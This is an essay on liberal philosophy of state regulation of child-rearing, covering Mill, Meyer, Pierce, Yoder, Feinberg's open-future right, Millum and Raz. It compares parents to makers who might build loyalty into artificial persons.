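# Autonomy and diversity in liberal thought on regulating upbringing, and what they imply for makers of loyal minds

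## Parents, the state and the child: the question and its terms

Liberal political philosophers hold that people should be free to live by their own convictions, and that anyone who restricts this freedom owes them a justification. Children complicate this principle because they have few settled convictions yet, and the adults who raise them largely decide which ones they will form. Since the 1970s, liberal philosophers have disagreed about how far the state may intervene in upbringing. Some want the state to ensure that every child becomes able to judge their parents' way of life and, if need be, leave it. Others would let religious and traditional communities raise their children to stay in those communities. A related question concerns artificial minds, whose makers could choose their values outright.

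Suppose a couple belong to a strict church and expect their daughter to marry and live within it. They want to take her out of school at fourteen, because high school would show her other ways of life at an age when she might choose one. The state wants her to stay for two more years so that she can see those other ways of life. A similar dispute between Wisconsin and Amish parents reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for the parents in 1972.

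A maker, meaning an individual, group or company that creates a new mind and chooses its initial values, can be compared to a parent. The maker could build in loyalty, a strong attachment to the maker or to an owner. If the new mind is an artificial person, a made being with the same moral status as a human person, then a maker who builds in loyalty has formed someone to stay. The maker can do this more thoroughly than parents can, because parents work over years on a child who has her own temperament and meets other people. Whether the state may restrain the maker depends in part on why it may restrain the parents.

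### Autonomy

Autonomy is the capacity to examine one's values and way of life, and to keep, revise or leave them for one's own reasons. A woman who stays in her church after weighing its teaching against the alternatives is as autonomous as a sister who does the same and leaves. A state can therefore want children to be able to leave the way of life they were raised in without wanting them to do so.

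Autonomy requires more than freedom from interference. Isaiah Berlin, the British philosopher, held that people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs them. By that measure, a grown woman is free if no law or relative keeps her in her community, even if she has never learned to picture a life elsewhere. Another strand of liberal thought, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* traces to Rousseau, Kant and Mill, holds that to be free she must also reflect critically on her ideals and not simply follow custom.

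Schinkel, in *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education* (2010), found that liberal definitions of autonomy usually centre on critical reflection but differ in what they add to it. Ian MacMullen, a political theorist, adds a commitment to keep reflecting. John White, Eamonn Callan and Meira Levinson, who all write on education, treat autonomy as an ideal of character that requires virtues such as openness and courage. Schinkel objects that few adults meet such standards, and thinks that even the bare capacity to question one's deepest beliefs is rarer than liberals suppose. He would define autonomy more broadly, as control over the state one is in, and treat it as a matter of degree. His objection is strongest against the more demanding definitions, because a law requiring schools to instil lifelong critical reflection would hold children to a standard that most of the voters who supported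 it do not meet.

Partly for this reason, some liberals set a more modest aim for education. The philosopher Harry Brighouse defends autonomy-facilitating education, which teaches children the skills to live autonomously but lets them decide whether to use those skills. Autonomy-promoting education, by contrast, tries to make children live autonomously.

### Autonomy or diversity, comprehensive or political

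Liberals who agree on what autonomy is still disagree about how important it is. Autonomy liberalism is the view that a liberal state should secure autonomy for every child, against the parents' wishes if necessary. Levinson, whom Schinkel quotes, argues that the liberal ideal "requires the intrusion of the state into the child's life" in the form of compulsory liberal schooling. Diversity liberalism is the view that a liberal state should protect differing ways of life, including those that do not value autonomy. Its leading defender is the American political theorist William Galston.

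Liberals also disagree about the grounds on which to argue. Comprehensive liberalism rests on a full account of what is valuable in life, whether or not that account ranks autonomy first. Beiner (2008) notes in *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism* that Kant and Mill are the standard examples. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed political liberalism as an alternative, in which the state must justify its power by reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever their faith or philosophy.

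Galston (2002) sets out Rawls's argument in *Liberal Pluralist Theory* before rejecting it. Rawls argues that free institutions normally lead people to many reasonable but conflicting doctrines. A majority that imposes basic rules for reasons specific to one doctrine implicitly denies the freedom and equality of citizens who oppose those rules on grounds of conscience. Citizens should therefore appeal to political values that others can share, such as the common defence or the general welfare, when they argue about basic institutions.

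The dispute between autonomy and diversity is easy to confuse with the dispute between comprehensive and political liberalism. The best-known autonomy liberals, from Mill to Joseph Raz, tie autonomy to living well, which is a comprehensive claim. Rawls offered political liberalism as the less demanding view. In a passage that Gingell and Winch quote in *Liberal democracy*, he says it requires "far less" of children's education than a liberalism that fosters autonomy and individuality. This makes it easy to assume that comprehensive liberals side with autonomy and political liberals with diversity.

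Galston is an exception to this pattern. He tolerates a great deal, yet in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* (2005) he calls his own theory "comprehensive" in Rawls's sense. It rests on value pluralism, the thesis that genuine goods are many, conflict with one another and have no single correct ranking. That is a claim about morality itself, and a church that holds its own way of life best for everyone will reject it. Galston thinks a government can declare what it takes to be true without disrespecting those who dissent, so long as it does not use force to silence them.

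Matthew Clayton, a British political philosopher, holds parents as well as governments to Rawls's demand for reasons that everyone can accept. Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, concludes that parents act illegitimately when they enrol a child in controversial religious practices. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, summarises his ground as respect for the independence of the adult whom the child will become. Ebels-Duggan, in *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, reaches the opposite result, arguing that political liberals should let reasonable citizens choose the worldview in which their own children learn.

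| | Comprehensive liberalism | Political liberalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy first** | Raz: in a modern society, people need autonomy to live well | Clayton: parents, like the state, must respect the child's independence |
| **Diversity first** | Galston: no single ranking of goods is correct, so the state should leave room for many ways of life | Ebels-Duggan: reasonable parents may choose the worldview of their child's education |

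Raz and Galston fit their cells well, but the political liberals fit theirs less well. Clayton protects a child's independence from other people's choices, which overlaps with the capacity to reflect but is not the same thing. Ebels-Duggan rejects the common reading of Rawls in which citizens set aside their deeper convictions in politics. Rawls is hard to place because the schooling he asks for may train children to question their upbringing, whether or not he intends it.

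Liberals' grounds for regulating upbringing determine what they may tell the couple with the fourteen-year-old. Raz can tell them that their daughter will live better if she learns to choose. A political liberal has to find a reason the couple could accept without giving up their faith, such as that their daughter should learn what a voter or juror needs to know.

### The child, the parents and the state

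The girl has a claim of her own, since she will live the life in question. In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg described this claim as a "right to an open future". But while she is small, someone else has to press it for her, and parents and the state compete to do so.

Parents base their authority partly on knowing the child and partly on their own convictions, because for many believers, raising children in a faith is part of living by it. Galston calls the freedom to live by one's deepest convictions about what gives life meaning and value "expressive liberty". In a review of Galston's *Liberal Pluralism*, Green objects that Galston extends this freedom from leading one's own life to leading the lives of others. Deciding to drop out of school differs from deciding to take another person out. Green also doubts that parents always know best, and asks whether religious parents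 understand the needs of a sceptical child. Parents still have authority, since somebody must decide for a small child, but these objections show that their religious freedom cannot settle the matter alone.

The state has two roles, and they can conflict. As a guardian it acts for the girl. As a government it also wants citizens, and it may prefer obedient or uniform ones to autonomous ones. In 1940 the Supreme Court allowed a Pennsylvania school board to make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag, which Witnesses regard as idolatry. Galston (2004), in *Freedom of Conscience*, recounts how Justice Felix Frankfurter defended the authorities' right to awaken in a child's mind thoughts contrary to the parents' own. An autonomy liberal might defend a biology lesson in the same words, but the school board was demanding a profession of loyalty. The Court reversed itself three years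 later, by six votes to three.

### Mill on state education

Before these debates, John Stuart Mill denied in *On Liberty* (1859) that raising children falls under the parents' own liberty. He thought a man should be free in his own concerns but not "free to do as he likes in acting for another", and he complained that public opinion treated a man's children as if they were literally a part of him. So he argued that the state should compel every parent to have a child educated up to a certain standard.

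Mill was equally firm that the state should not run the schools, except perhaps as one competitor among many. A general state education, he wrote, is "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He proposed instead that every child take public examinations from an early age, at first in reading and then each year on a wider range of subjects. If a child failed, the father would face a moderate fine, which he could work off if necessary, and the child would be sent to school at the father's expense. Examinations above the minimum level would be voluntary.

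On religion and politics, Mill's examiners would ask only who holds an opinion and on what grounds, never whether it is true. Parents could still bring up their children as churchmen or dissenters, and the state would only ensure that they were "instructed churchmen, or instructed dissenters". Mill prized individuality highly, yet his scheme demands little. A child could pass every exam without ever questioning her own faith. The scheme would give children information about rival views, which is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient.

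Mill's principle applies beyond schools. He argued that causing a human being to exist is among the most responsible of acts, and that doing so without giving that being the ordinary chances of a desirable existence is a crime against it. He was writing about human parents, but the reasoning applies to anyone who brings a person into being. It implies that a maker whose creations suffer would be in the wrong, but it is a weaker objection to a maker whose creations are loyal and content. Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, Mill argues that no one can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice. That argument is more relevant to loyal creations, though a mind with built-in loyalty has not even made such a choice.

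### Meyer and Pierce

American courts took up the question because of two attempts to make children more alike. In 1919 Nebraska forbade schools to teach in any language but English, or to teach a modern foreign language to a child who had not passed the eighth grade. The state convicted a teacher at a Lutheran school for teaching a ten-year-old to read German from a collection of Bible stories. Nebraska's supreme court upheld the law, reasoning that children who grew up in their parents' language would always think in it and take in ideas foreign to the country's interests.

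In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The justices held that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment includes the right to "establish a home and bring up children". They tied parents' right of control to a duty to educate. They also agreed that a state may go very far to improve its citizens, but held that it may not pursue even a desirable end by unconstitutional means.

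Oregon's voters went further in 1922, requiring nearly all children between eight and sixteen to attend public schools, which would have closed most private primary schools. A Catholic teaching order and a military academy sued. Oregon's lawyers replied that the state stands as a parent to all minors, and the governor's side warned of disloyalty and bolshevism. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), declaring that "the child is not the mere creature of the State". The schools' complaint had also mentioned a right of the child to influence the choice of school, but the justices based their decision on the liberty of parents and the property of the schools.

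Galston, in *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism* (1999), reads *Meyer* and *Pierce*, together with the Amish case, as dividing authority between parents and the state. The state may require parents to educate their children and may set some minimum content, while parents keep a wide choice of means. This describes the outcomes fairly, but *Meyer* and *Pierce* were easy cases for anyone who values autonomy. German lessons and Catholic schools gave children something the state wanted to take away, so protecting the parents' liberty also protected the child's range of choice. Neither case involved parents who wanted their children to learn less so that they would stay in the community.

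In *Pierce*, the Court also accepted that corporations could not claim the liberty that parents have, and it protected only the corporations' business and property. American courts have since extended more of the rights of persons to companies. Still, a company that wants as much latitude as a parent would need a better argument than that it also forms minds.

### Public limits, from mild to severe

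State interference ranges from a refused grant to a prison sentence, so "May the state interfere?" is too coarse a question. A public limit is any measure by which the state restrains a parent or a maker. The main limits on parents are roughly as follows.

1. Withdrawing funds. The parents may carry on at their own expense. Green points out that many religious groups ask for more than permission and want tax credits for their schools as well.
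2. Inspection. Officials visit the school or test the child, as in Mill's examinations.
3. Required subjects. The state adds to what the child learns and leaves the rest to the parents.
4. Compulsory attendance. The child must spend set years in a school, often among children from other homes.
5. Removal of the child. The state gives the child into someone else's care.
6. Criminal punishment. The state fines or imprisons the parents for what they did or failed to do.

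In *Pierce*, nobody disputed that a state may inspect schools, require attendance at some school and insist on studies "plainly essential to good citizenship". Oregon lost because it left parents no choice of school.

The order is only approximate. The milder rules are usually enforced by punishment. An Oregon parent who kept a child out of public school would have faced a fine of five to a hundred dollars, up to thirty days in jail, or both. Most parents would rather pay such a fine than lose their child. The content of a rule matters too. Galston suggests that forcing people to speak or act against their faith is more serious than forbidding something their faith requires, so a compulsory creed would be more serious than a compulsory subject, although both take up an hour of the school day. Mill's examiners would avoid the more serious kind of compulsion, because they would question an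 atheist on the evidences of Christianity without asking for belief.

Several of these measures would come too late if applied to a maker. A school can still show other ways of life to a girl of fourteen whose parents have raised her to stay. A mind that is created loyal may judge everything a school shows it by that loyalty, and it would still be loyal if it were taken from its maker. Unless someone alters the mind's values afterwards, which the mind might resist, a limit on built-in loyalty has to bind the maker before the mind exists, through inspection of the design or a prohibition.

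## The Amish schooling case and the right to an open future, from 1972

*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1972, concerned a Wisconsin law that required anyone in charge of a child between seven and sixteen to send the child to a public or private school. A parent who refused faced a fine of five to fifty dollars, up to three months in jail, or both. In Green County, three fathers kept their children at home after they finished eighth grade in public school. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy belonged to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. The county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each.

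The Amish accepted schooling through eighth grade, which they thought was enough for their children to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders when necessary. They objected to high school because it would surround the children with competition, ambition and worldly friends in the years when they had to learn the work of a farmer or housewife and prepare for adult baptism, which commits a person to the rules of the church. The parents offered practical training at home instead.

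Before the trial, the parents' lawyer suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used. Amish teenagers there spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school, where an Amish teacher taught them English, mathematics, health and social studies. For the rest of the week they did farm and household work, supervised by their parents, and recorded it in a journal. Wisconsin's superintendent of schools rejected the proposal, saying it was not "substantially equivalent" to what local schools provided.

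### The majority's tests

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the seven justices who took part. He first considered whether the parents' objection was religious. He wrote that someone who rejected modern society on philosophical grounds, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, could not claim an exemption under the First Amendment, but that the Amish could because their faith governed nearly everything they did. Wisconsin conceded that they were sincere. Burger also found that the law burdened them severely. It forced them to act against their beliefs, and John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish society, had testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their church community in the United States.

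Wisconsin could still win by showing an interest "of the highest order" that it could not serve in another way. In applying this test, Burger asked what the state would gain from one or two more years of school for these particular children, after the eight they already had and alongside the training they would get at home, rather than weighing public education as a whole against the Amish religion. This framing did much to decide the case, because few general laws look essential when a judge examines only the last part of what they require.

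The state said it needed citizens who could take part in politics and adults who could support themselves. Burger accepted both aims and found that the Amish already met them. The evidence for this all concerned people who had stayed in the community. None of the Amish in Green County had ever been known to commit a crime or take public assistance, and none was unemployed. Donald Erickson, an expert on education, called their learning by doing an ideal preparation for adult life in an Amish community.

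Burger's opinion is weakest in its answer to Wisconsin's concern about people who leave the Amish. He called the concern speculative, saying that there was no specific evidence that the Amish lost members and that anyone with their work habits would find a job. Yet Hostetler himself had testified to such losses, as Justice Byron White pointed out in a concurring opinion. Justice William Douglas cited Hostetler's finding that 30 per cent had left one Pennsylvania church, and other reports of rates up to 50 per cent. These figures support both sides, because they mean that many Amish children will need to make a living elsewhere, but also that an Amish upbringing does not prevent people from leaving.

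The state's last argument was that it could act as the children's guardian whatever their parents wanted. Burger answered that if the state could "save" a child from Amish parents by requiring two more years of school, it would largely determine the child's religious future. He allowed that the state may step in where parents endanger a child's health or safety, or where their decisions might significantly burden society.

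Burger kept the exemption narrow. He relied on the three centuries of Amish history, doubted that many other groups could make the same showing, and warned that the ruling was not meant for groups claiming to have recently discovered a more enlightened way to raise children. Later courts have had to decide how literally to take these limits. White was more hesitant. He thought the question was close, and said the case would have been very different if the parents had refused all schooling. He thought the state may legitimately try to give children an option other than the life they have led so far, but that eight grades of school had already largely done so.

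### Douglas and the children's own wishes

Douglas objected that his colleagues had treated the case as a contest between the parents and the state. He argued that an exemption would impose the parents' idea of religious duty on children old enough to have ideas of their own. He agreed with the majority about Jonas Yoder, because Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school. But nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy. Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear them before exempting their fathers, and he thought this was practical because a 1968 survey had counted only 256 school-age Amish children in the state. A child might want to be a pianist or an oceanographer, he wrote, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one.

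Burger replied that the children were not parties to the case. Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and it had never claimed that they were keeping their children from school against the children's wishes. He left open what a court should do if a child wanted to go. His reply was reasonable as an answer about the scope of a criminal appeal, but it did not address Douglas's moral point.

A hearing would also have done less for the children than Douglas hoped. In the part of Frieda's testimony that Justice Potter Stewart quoted, a lawyer asks whether religion was her only reason for staying away from school, and she twice answers yes. A girl who had thought the matter through would give the same answers as one whose upbringing had prepared her for Amish life as her parents intended. Asking children what they want does little for those who have never had the means to disagree with their parents,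 though it protects those who already disagree.

### Feinberg's rights held in trust

Joel Feinberg's essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) argues for protecting the adult whom the child will become. As Murdoch (2014) explains in *Re-defining an Open Future*, Feinberg starts by classifying rights according to who can hold them. Adults and children share some rights, which he called A-C rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. A rights, such as the right to vote or to practise a religion of one's choice, belong only to adults because using them takes mature judgement. C rights belong mainly to children, and they come in two sorts. Dependency rights are claims to food, shelter and care. "Rights-in-trust" resemble adult rights of choice, but somebody must keep them safe until the child can use them.

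A parent can violate a right in trust years before the child can exercise it. Feinberg's example was a two-month-old baby, who cannot walk but will one day have the right to walk down a public pavement. Anyone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated that right. Dena Davis, who writes on genetics and parental choice, gives the similar example of sterilising a young child. Feinberg argued that a parent can close off a career or a religion in the same way, leaving the grown child with a legal right to choose it but no real chance of doing so. He called all such rights together the right to an open future.

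Since the rights protect a future adult, the child's present wishes do not settle what the guardians should do. Feinberg wrote that respect for a child's later autonomy often requires preventing "his free choice now". He would therefore have a reason to keep a fourteen-year-old in school even if the child, like Frieda Yoder, preferred to leave. Douglas would have deferred to a mature child's preference.

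Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values by teaching and example, and thought their affection for the child put them in a privileged position to do so. Murdoch concludes that the right to an open future is compatible with a religious education, as long as the child can still choose another conception of a good life on reaching adulthood.

Feinberg rejected Burger's reasoning in the Amish case but declined to call the decision mistaken. He praised Burger's sensitivity to the parents' interests but thought he showed very little concern for the child's interest in choosing an occupation. He also thought Burger was wrong to describe more schooling as a transfer of influence from the parents to the state. In Feinberg's view, the state should intervene, if at all, so that the child can later decide the religious question for herself. He accepted the result because, like White, he judged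 the difference between eight and ten years of school to be minor for the child but possibly crucial to the survival of the Amish as a sect.

Bandman (2001) argues in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* that this is inconsistent. Feinberg had written that education should send children into the world with as many opportunities as possible, and Bandman asks how many pupils who leave after the eighth grade ever go back to finish. If few do, two missed years can keep them out of most professions for good. Bandman would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as liberty.

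The charge of inconsistency goes a little too far, because one can believe in a right and still accept a small infringement of it for the sake of something weightier. But Feinberg's concession weakens his position considerably. The weightier consideration here is the survival of a community, which depends on keeping children like Frieda. If that survival counts against her claim, any closed community, one that limits its children's contact with other ways of life in order to keep them as members, can use the same argument. The argument will also be strongest for the groups that most depend on their children staying.

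### How a child can help to make herself

The adult Feinberg wanted to protect is partly the product of the upbringing in dispute, and he saw that this threatened his whole argument. To determine her own life, a grown woman must already have a self. She cannot have made that self alone, because she would have needed an earlier self to make it, and so on without end. The same difficulty affects a child's good, which Feinberg took to lie in fulfilling her own interests and talents. Parents cannot simply consult those interests when deciding how to raise her, because to some extent their decisions create them. Amish parents who raise a daughter to be a contented farmer's wife can therefore say that they have fulfilled the interests and talents she has.

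Feinberg answered that the apparent circle rests on two exaggerations. No child is wholly unformed. Heredity and her earliest surroundings give a newborn a rudimentary character before her parents face any question about schools or churches, and parents who care about her autonomy must respect it. She also doesn't need a finished character before she can help shape it. A restless baby already affects how her parents handle her, and by six she will be choosing some friends and dropping others. At each stage, outside influences and the child's earlier, less formed self together shape her, and her own share in the shaping grows until she is in charge of her life.

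This answers the charge of paradox well, because it shows how self-determination can begin without a self that made itself. It is less helpful as a guide to raising children. On this account every child, including every Amish child, has some share in her own making, and Feinberg does not say how large that share must be. Murdoch adds that this share can shrink. If parents discourage the child's early inclinations and shut out every influence except their own, she may play a smaller part at each stage.

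Feinberg suggested that parents serve a child best by strengthening her basic tendencies as they appear. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), replies that this is often bad advice, because parents sometimes need to work against those tendencies. A lazy child benefits from exercise, and a shy one from practice being around other people. Parents who left their daughter's moral character to her own inclinations, saying they wanted her to shape it herself, would be neglecting her.

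The answer also assumes that nobody chose the baby's starting point. Bartek Chomanski, a philosopher who writes about artificial persons, has discussed this because their makers could choose their starting points.

### How many futures can stay open

Claudia Mills, an American philosopher and children's author, gave the most direct reply to Feinberg. In *The child's right to an open future?*, Mills (2003) questions whether keeping a child's future open is possible or desirable. No upbringing keeps every option open, since the time a child spends on one thing can't be spent on another. William Galston has similar doubts, arguing that families cannot help shaping children in particular ways.

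The force of the objection depends on how much openness Feinberg meant, and he was inconsistent. In some passages he calls for as many open options as possible, while in others he says only that certain "key options" must not be closed. Millum distinguishes three interpretations of the right. On the strong interpretation, children have a right to as many open options as possible. On the moderate one, they have a right to a reasonable range of skills and options. On the weak one, the right protects only their development into people capable of making choices.

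Suppose the parents of a musical six-year-old girl are wondering whether to train her as a violinist, and she will have twenty free hours a week until she is eighteen, or about 12,500 hours. Suppose also that a concert career takes 10,000 hours of practice and that competitive gymnastics, for which she also has a gift, takes 8,000. She doesn't have enough hours for both, so her parents cannot keep both careers open. If they choose the violin, gymnastics closes. If they spread her time over swimming, chess, drama and two languages, both careers close, although she gets a taste of many things.

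On the strong interpretation, her parents must find the use of those hours that leaves the most options. This probably rules out serious training of any kind, because training for a concert career would take most of her time and add only one option. Feinberg grounded the right partly in self-fulfilment, yet it would then forbid parents to develop a child's greatest talent. There is also no obvious way to count options. Soloist, orchestral player and music teacher might be one option or three, and the parents' duty would depend on the answer.

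The moderate interpretation is more sensible. It lets the parents train a violinist as long as she also learns enough to quit if she comes to hate it and earn her living another way. Closing off gymnastics wrongs nobody. Philosophers who now defend the right understand it roughly this way. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, answers Mills by asking parents to help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options", along with the skills to find information and think critically about it. Mills's point that some options always close is no objection to a duty this limited.

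But suppose the violinist's parents take her out of school at fourteen so that she can practise all day. A defender of the moderate interpretation may well object that the violinist would then have eight grades of schooling and one demanding trade, which is about what Frieda Yoder had. If that range is too narrow for the violinist, it is hard to see why it should be enough for Frieda. One might say that Frieda is worse off in another respect, because her parents have taught her that every other way of life is wrong, while the violinist may admire lives she can no longer lead. That difference concerns what each girl can take seriously, not how many careers she could enter.

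Ebels-Duggan, in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, thinks Feinberg cared most about this. On her reading, an option is open to a person only if it seems "live" to her, something she could consider for her own life. She points out that good parents deliberately close some options in this sense. They raise children who could not seriously consider a life of complete selfishness, and nobody thinks this wrongs the children. So parents have to decide which options should stay live, and they can do this only by relying on their own view of what is valuable. Amish parents who rely on theirs will conclude that they are denying their children nothing worth having.

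Ebels-Duggan concludes that Feinberg cannot present an open future as a neutral alternative to teaching children one view of the good. Feinberg must instead object to the Amish belief that theirs is the only right way to live. He may be right to object, but a state that intervenes on this ground is correcting the parents' convictions and can no longer claim that it is only protecting the child's freedom to choose. Ebels-Duggan extends the point to skills and information, since someone must also decide which of these a child needs. The point is weaker there, because reading, arithmetic and some knowledge of how other people live are useful in almost any life, and the Amish themselves taught the first two.

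High school can also close options. If Hostetler was right, two more years among worldly teenagers would have left some Amish children unable to settle into Amish life. A state that requires those years removes one possible future while adding others, and it has to judge that the exchange is worthwhile. For this reason Frank Dietrich, a German philosopher, argues that the right to an open future depends on perfectionist liberalism, which lets the state act on a view of what makes lives go well.

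### Millum's search for a foundation

People who apply the right to an open future to new cases, such as genetic testing or cochlear implants for deaf children, usually assume that Feinberg proved it exists. Millum looked for that proof. A proof that derived children's rights from adults' rights would settle many disputes, because liberals agree far more about the rights of adults than about those of children.

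In his reconstruction, we start with a right of choice that adults have and list the actions it protects. We then work out which capacities, skills and options a person needs to perform those actions. The child has a right to keep any of these that a parent could close off during childhood. Nothing in the procedure picks out some options as more important than others, so it leads to the strong interpretation, whichever interpretation Feinberg preferred.

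Millum thinks the results refute it. Adults have a right to publish newspapers and broadcast their political views, but if every child had to reach adulthood with the means to do so, the expense would ruin parents or taxpayers. A defender might retreat to a purely negative duty, under which parents must only refrain from closing options. In response, Millum imagines a father, Graeme, who lives near a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise his baby daughter at home, free of charge, and Graeme refuses. Millum also imagines a mother, Shamina, who takes a better job in another city, where her musical son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons. Both parents close an option that their children would have had the right to take up as adults, yet it seems absurd to say that either has violated the child's rights.

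The example of the baby's legs does not support the argument. Cutting them off would be wrong even if the child were never expected to walk, because it violates her present right to bodily integrity. It also destroys a capacity, whereas disputes about upbringing are mostly about options. A person can have the right to own property while owning nothing. Similarly, she can have the right to choose her work even if no one was obliged to keep any particular career open for her.

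Feinberg might instead appeal directly to respect for autonomy, arguing that if other people may not make certain choices for an adult, they may not make them for her in advance, while she is a child. Millum calls this argument invalid because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If a pen's owner agrees today to lend it, a friend may take it, even if the owner refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child has not yet made any autonomous decision for her parents to respect.

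This part of Millum's case is less secure than the rest. The man who owns the pen is already autonomous, and Millum concedes in a note that the point may not carry over to someone who is not yet autonomous. A person who hides a bomb set to explode in thirty years wrongs its victims even if none of them has been born yet, so future rights can limit what people do now. But the bomb's victims will have a right to their lives, and Feinberg still has to show that an adult has a right to the options her parents closed. Millum's distinction between capacities and options is the stronger objection, and the bomb example does not refute it.

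He accepts that children are owed a reasonable range of skills and opportunities, but he objects that Feinberg gives no way of telling what range is reasonable. Deciding that requires asking what is good for the child, what her parents may fairly keep for themselves and what the state can afford. Once those questions are answered, the right to an open future adds nothing. *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025) concludes more firmly that no compelling argument supports a distinct right of this kind, and that its defensible parts follow from the child's interests or from other rights that nobody disputes.

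Millum also separates options from preferences. An adult's rights allow other people to influence what she wants, except by certain means, such as hypnotising her without her consent. A right derived from adult rights therefore cannot forbid parents to influence what a child will want, although brainwashing would still be wrong, because it damages her capacity to think for herself. By the same reasoning, giving an artificial person a strong attachment would not in itself violate a right to an open future. A critic would have to show that the attachment left the new mind less able to think, or that its maker used an illegitimate means.

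That leaves the weak interpretation, on which a child has a claim to become someone able to choose. Millum thinks most philosophers accept this interpretation and that it will settle few of their disagreements, but he adds that they may not have recognised everything it implies. He cites Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, two critics of the *Yoder* decision, who think being able to choose includes being able to reflect critically on one's values. If they are right, an Amish child could have a strong claim to more schooling, even though no one owes her the largest possible number of careers.

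## The case for requiring education for autonomy, from 1986

Most liberals accept that a child has a claim to become someone able to choose. They disagree about whether the state may compel parents and schools to meet that claim, and about how much schooling it takes. From 1986, several philosophers argued for compulsion without relying on Feinberg's right to an open future. They appealed instead to what a child needs to live well, what a democracy needs from its citizens, or what parents may do to another person.

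### Autonomy as a condition of living well

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, gave the most influential account of why autonomy matters in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions for it: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means not being coerced or manipulated by others. Raz illustrated the need for options with two imaginary people. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to live there for the rest of his life, but he can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and when to scratch his ear. A woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so every choice she makes is about staying alive. Neither is autonomous, because neither has an adequate range of options.

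Raz thought that people need autonomy in modern societies, but not everywhere. In a village where sons take up their fathers' trades and families arrange marriages, someone might live well without it. In modern societies, technology, work and beliefs keep changing, so people must be able "to adjust, to acquire new skills, to move from one subculture to another". John White, following Raz, used this claim to defend compulsory schooling for autonomy.

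1. In a modern society, people have to choose their own work, partners and beliefs, and keep adapting as conditions change.
2. Nobody can live well in such a society without autonomy, whatever their idea of living well.
3. The state should ensure that every child is able to live well.
4. Therefore the state should require an education for autonomy, even if the parents object.

The claim that nobody can live well without autonomy is too strong. Schinkel points out that many people never examine their deepest values and still have good health, close friends, loving families and work they enjoy. They say their lives are going well, and a philosopher who tells them otherwise is probably relying on a private standard of a good life. Schinkel also asks why a modern society should not be free to change until its members no longer need autonomy. The Amish have done something like this on a small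 scale. An Amish farmer lives in the United States but meets few of the pressures that Raz described, so White's argument is more convincing for children who will leave the community than for those who will stay.

Raz was reluctant to use force against communities that do not support autonomy. He thought they harm the children they raise, and his version of Mill's harm principle permits coercion to prevent such harm, but he concluded that liberals should often tolerate them. Adults who have never developed the capacity for autonomy may be unable to build a rewarding life elsewhere, so a state that broke up their community could leave them with nothing. Raz was willing to see such communities change gradually, but he would let them continue as long as they were viable and offered acceptable prospects to their members, including the young. His 1994 essay "Multiculturalism", as Weinstock (2023)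 notes, discusses only communities that both wish and are able "to perpetuate themselves".

A person can therefore value autonomy highly, believe that an upbringing damages it, and still have an autonomy-based reason not to intervene. But Raz's reason applies mainly to adults, whose characters have already formed. A six-year-old can still acquire the capacity her parents lack, and sending her to school does not break up her community as dispersing its members would. How far Raz's tolerance extends to schooling depends on whether a few more years in class would change the Amish slowly or destroy their community, a factual question that also divided the parties in *Yoder*.

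Raz's view also requires officials to judge which options are worthwhile. He held that autonomy is valuable "only if exercised in pursuit of the good", as Penner quotes him in *Taking Raz Seriously*. On this view, a state that discourages a worthless option takes nothing of value from anyone's autonomy, provided it leaves basic liberties alone. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on his argument, finds this too strong and holds that bad options can matter to autonomy too. On either view, officials who follow Raz must decide whether a closed community's way of life is good before they know how much would be lost by making it harder to pass on.

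### What a democracy may teach

Amy Gutmann, an American political theorist, began *Democratic Education* (1987) by asking who should have authority over the education of future citizens. She rejected three answers. Plato would give all authority to the state because he thought its rulers would know what the good life is. Others, including John Locke and Thomas Aquinas in Gutmann's reading, would give it all to parents. Liberals in the tradition of Mill would have educators stay neutral about good lives and give each child the widest possible choice.

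*Supplement For Third Class* (Hauptli, 2023), a set of university course notes, quotes Gutmann's replies. She argued that even a state that was right about the good life could not ignore parents and citizens, who have a legitimate interest in passing on some of their own values. A state that left everything to parents would give up its best means of teaching citizens to respect one another. Children cannot choose sensibly among ways of life until someone has shaped their character, so an education that aimed only at the widest choice would defeat itself. Gutmann concluded that parents, citizens and professional teachers should share authority.

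They must all observe two limits, which Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & democratic education*, calls nonrepression and nondiscrimination. Nonrepression forbids the state, and any group within it, to use education to restrict rational deliberation about different conceptions of good lives and good societies. It also requires the state to cultivate the capacity for that deliberation. Nondiscrimination extends this to every child who can be educated, so a community may not, for instance, teach its sons to reason and its daughters only to obey. The argument has four steps.

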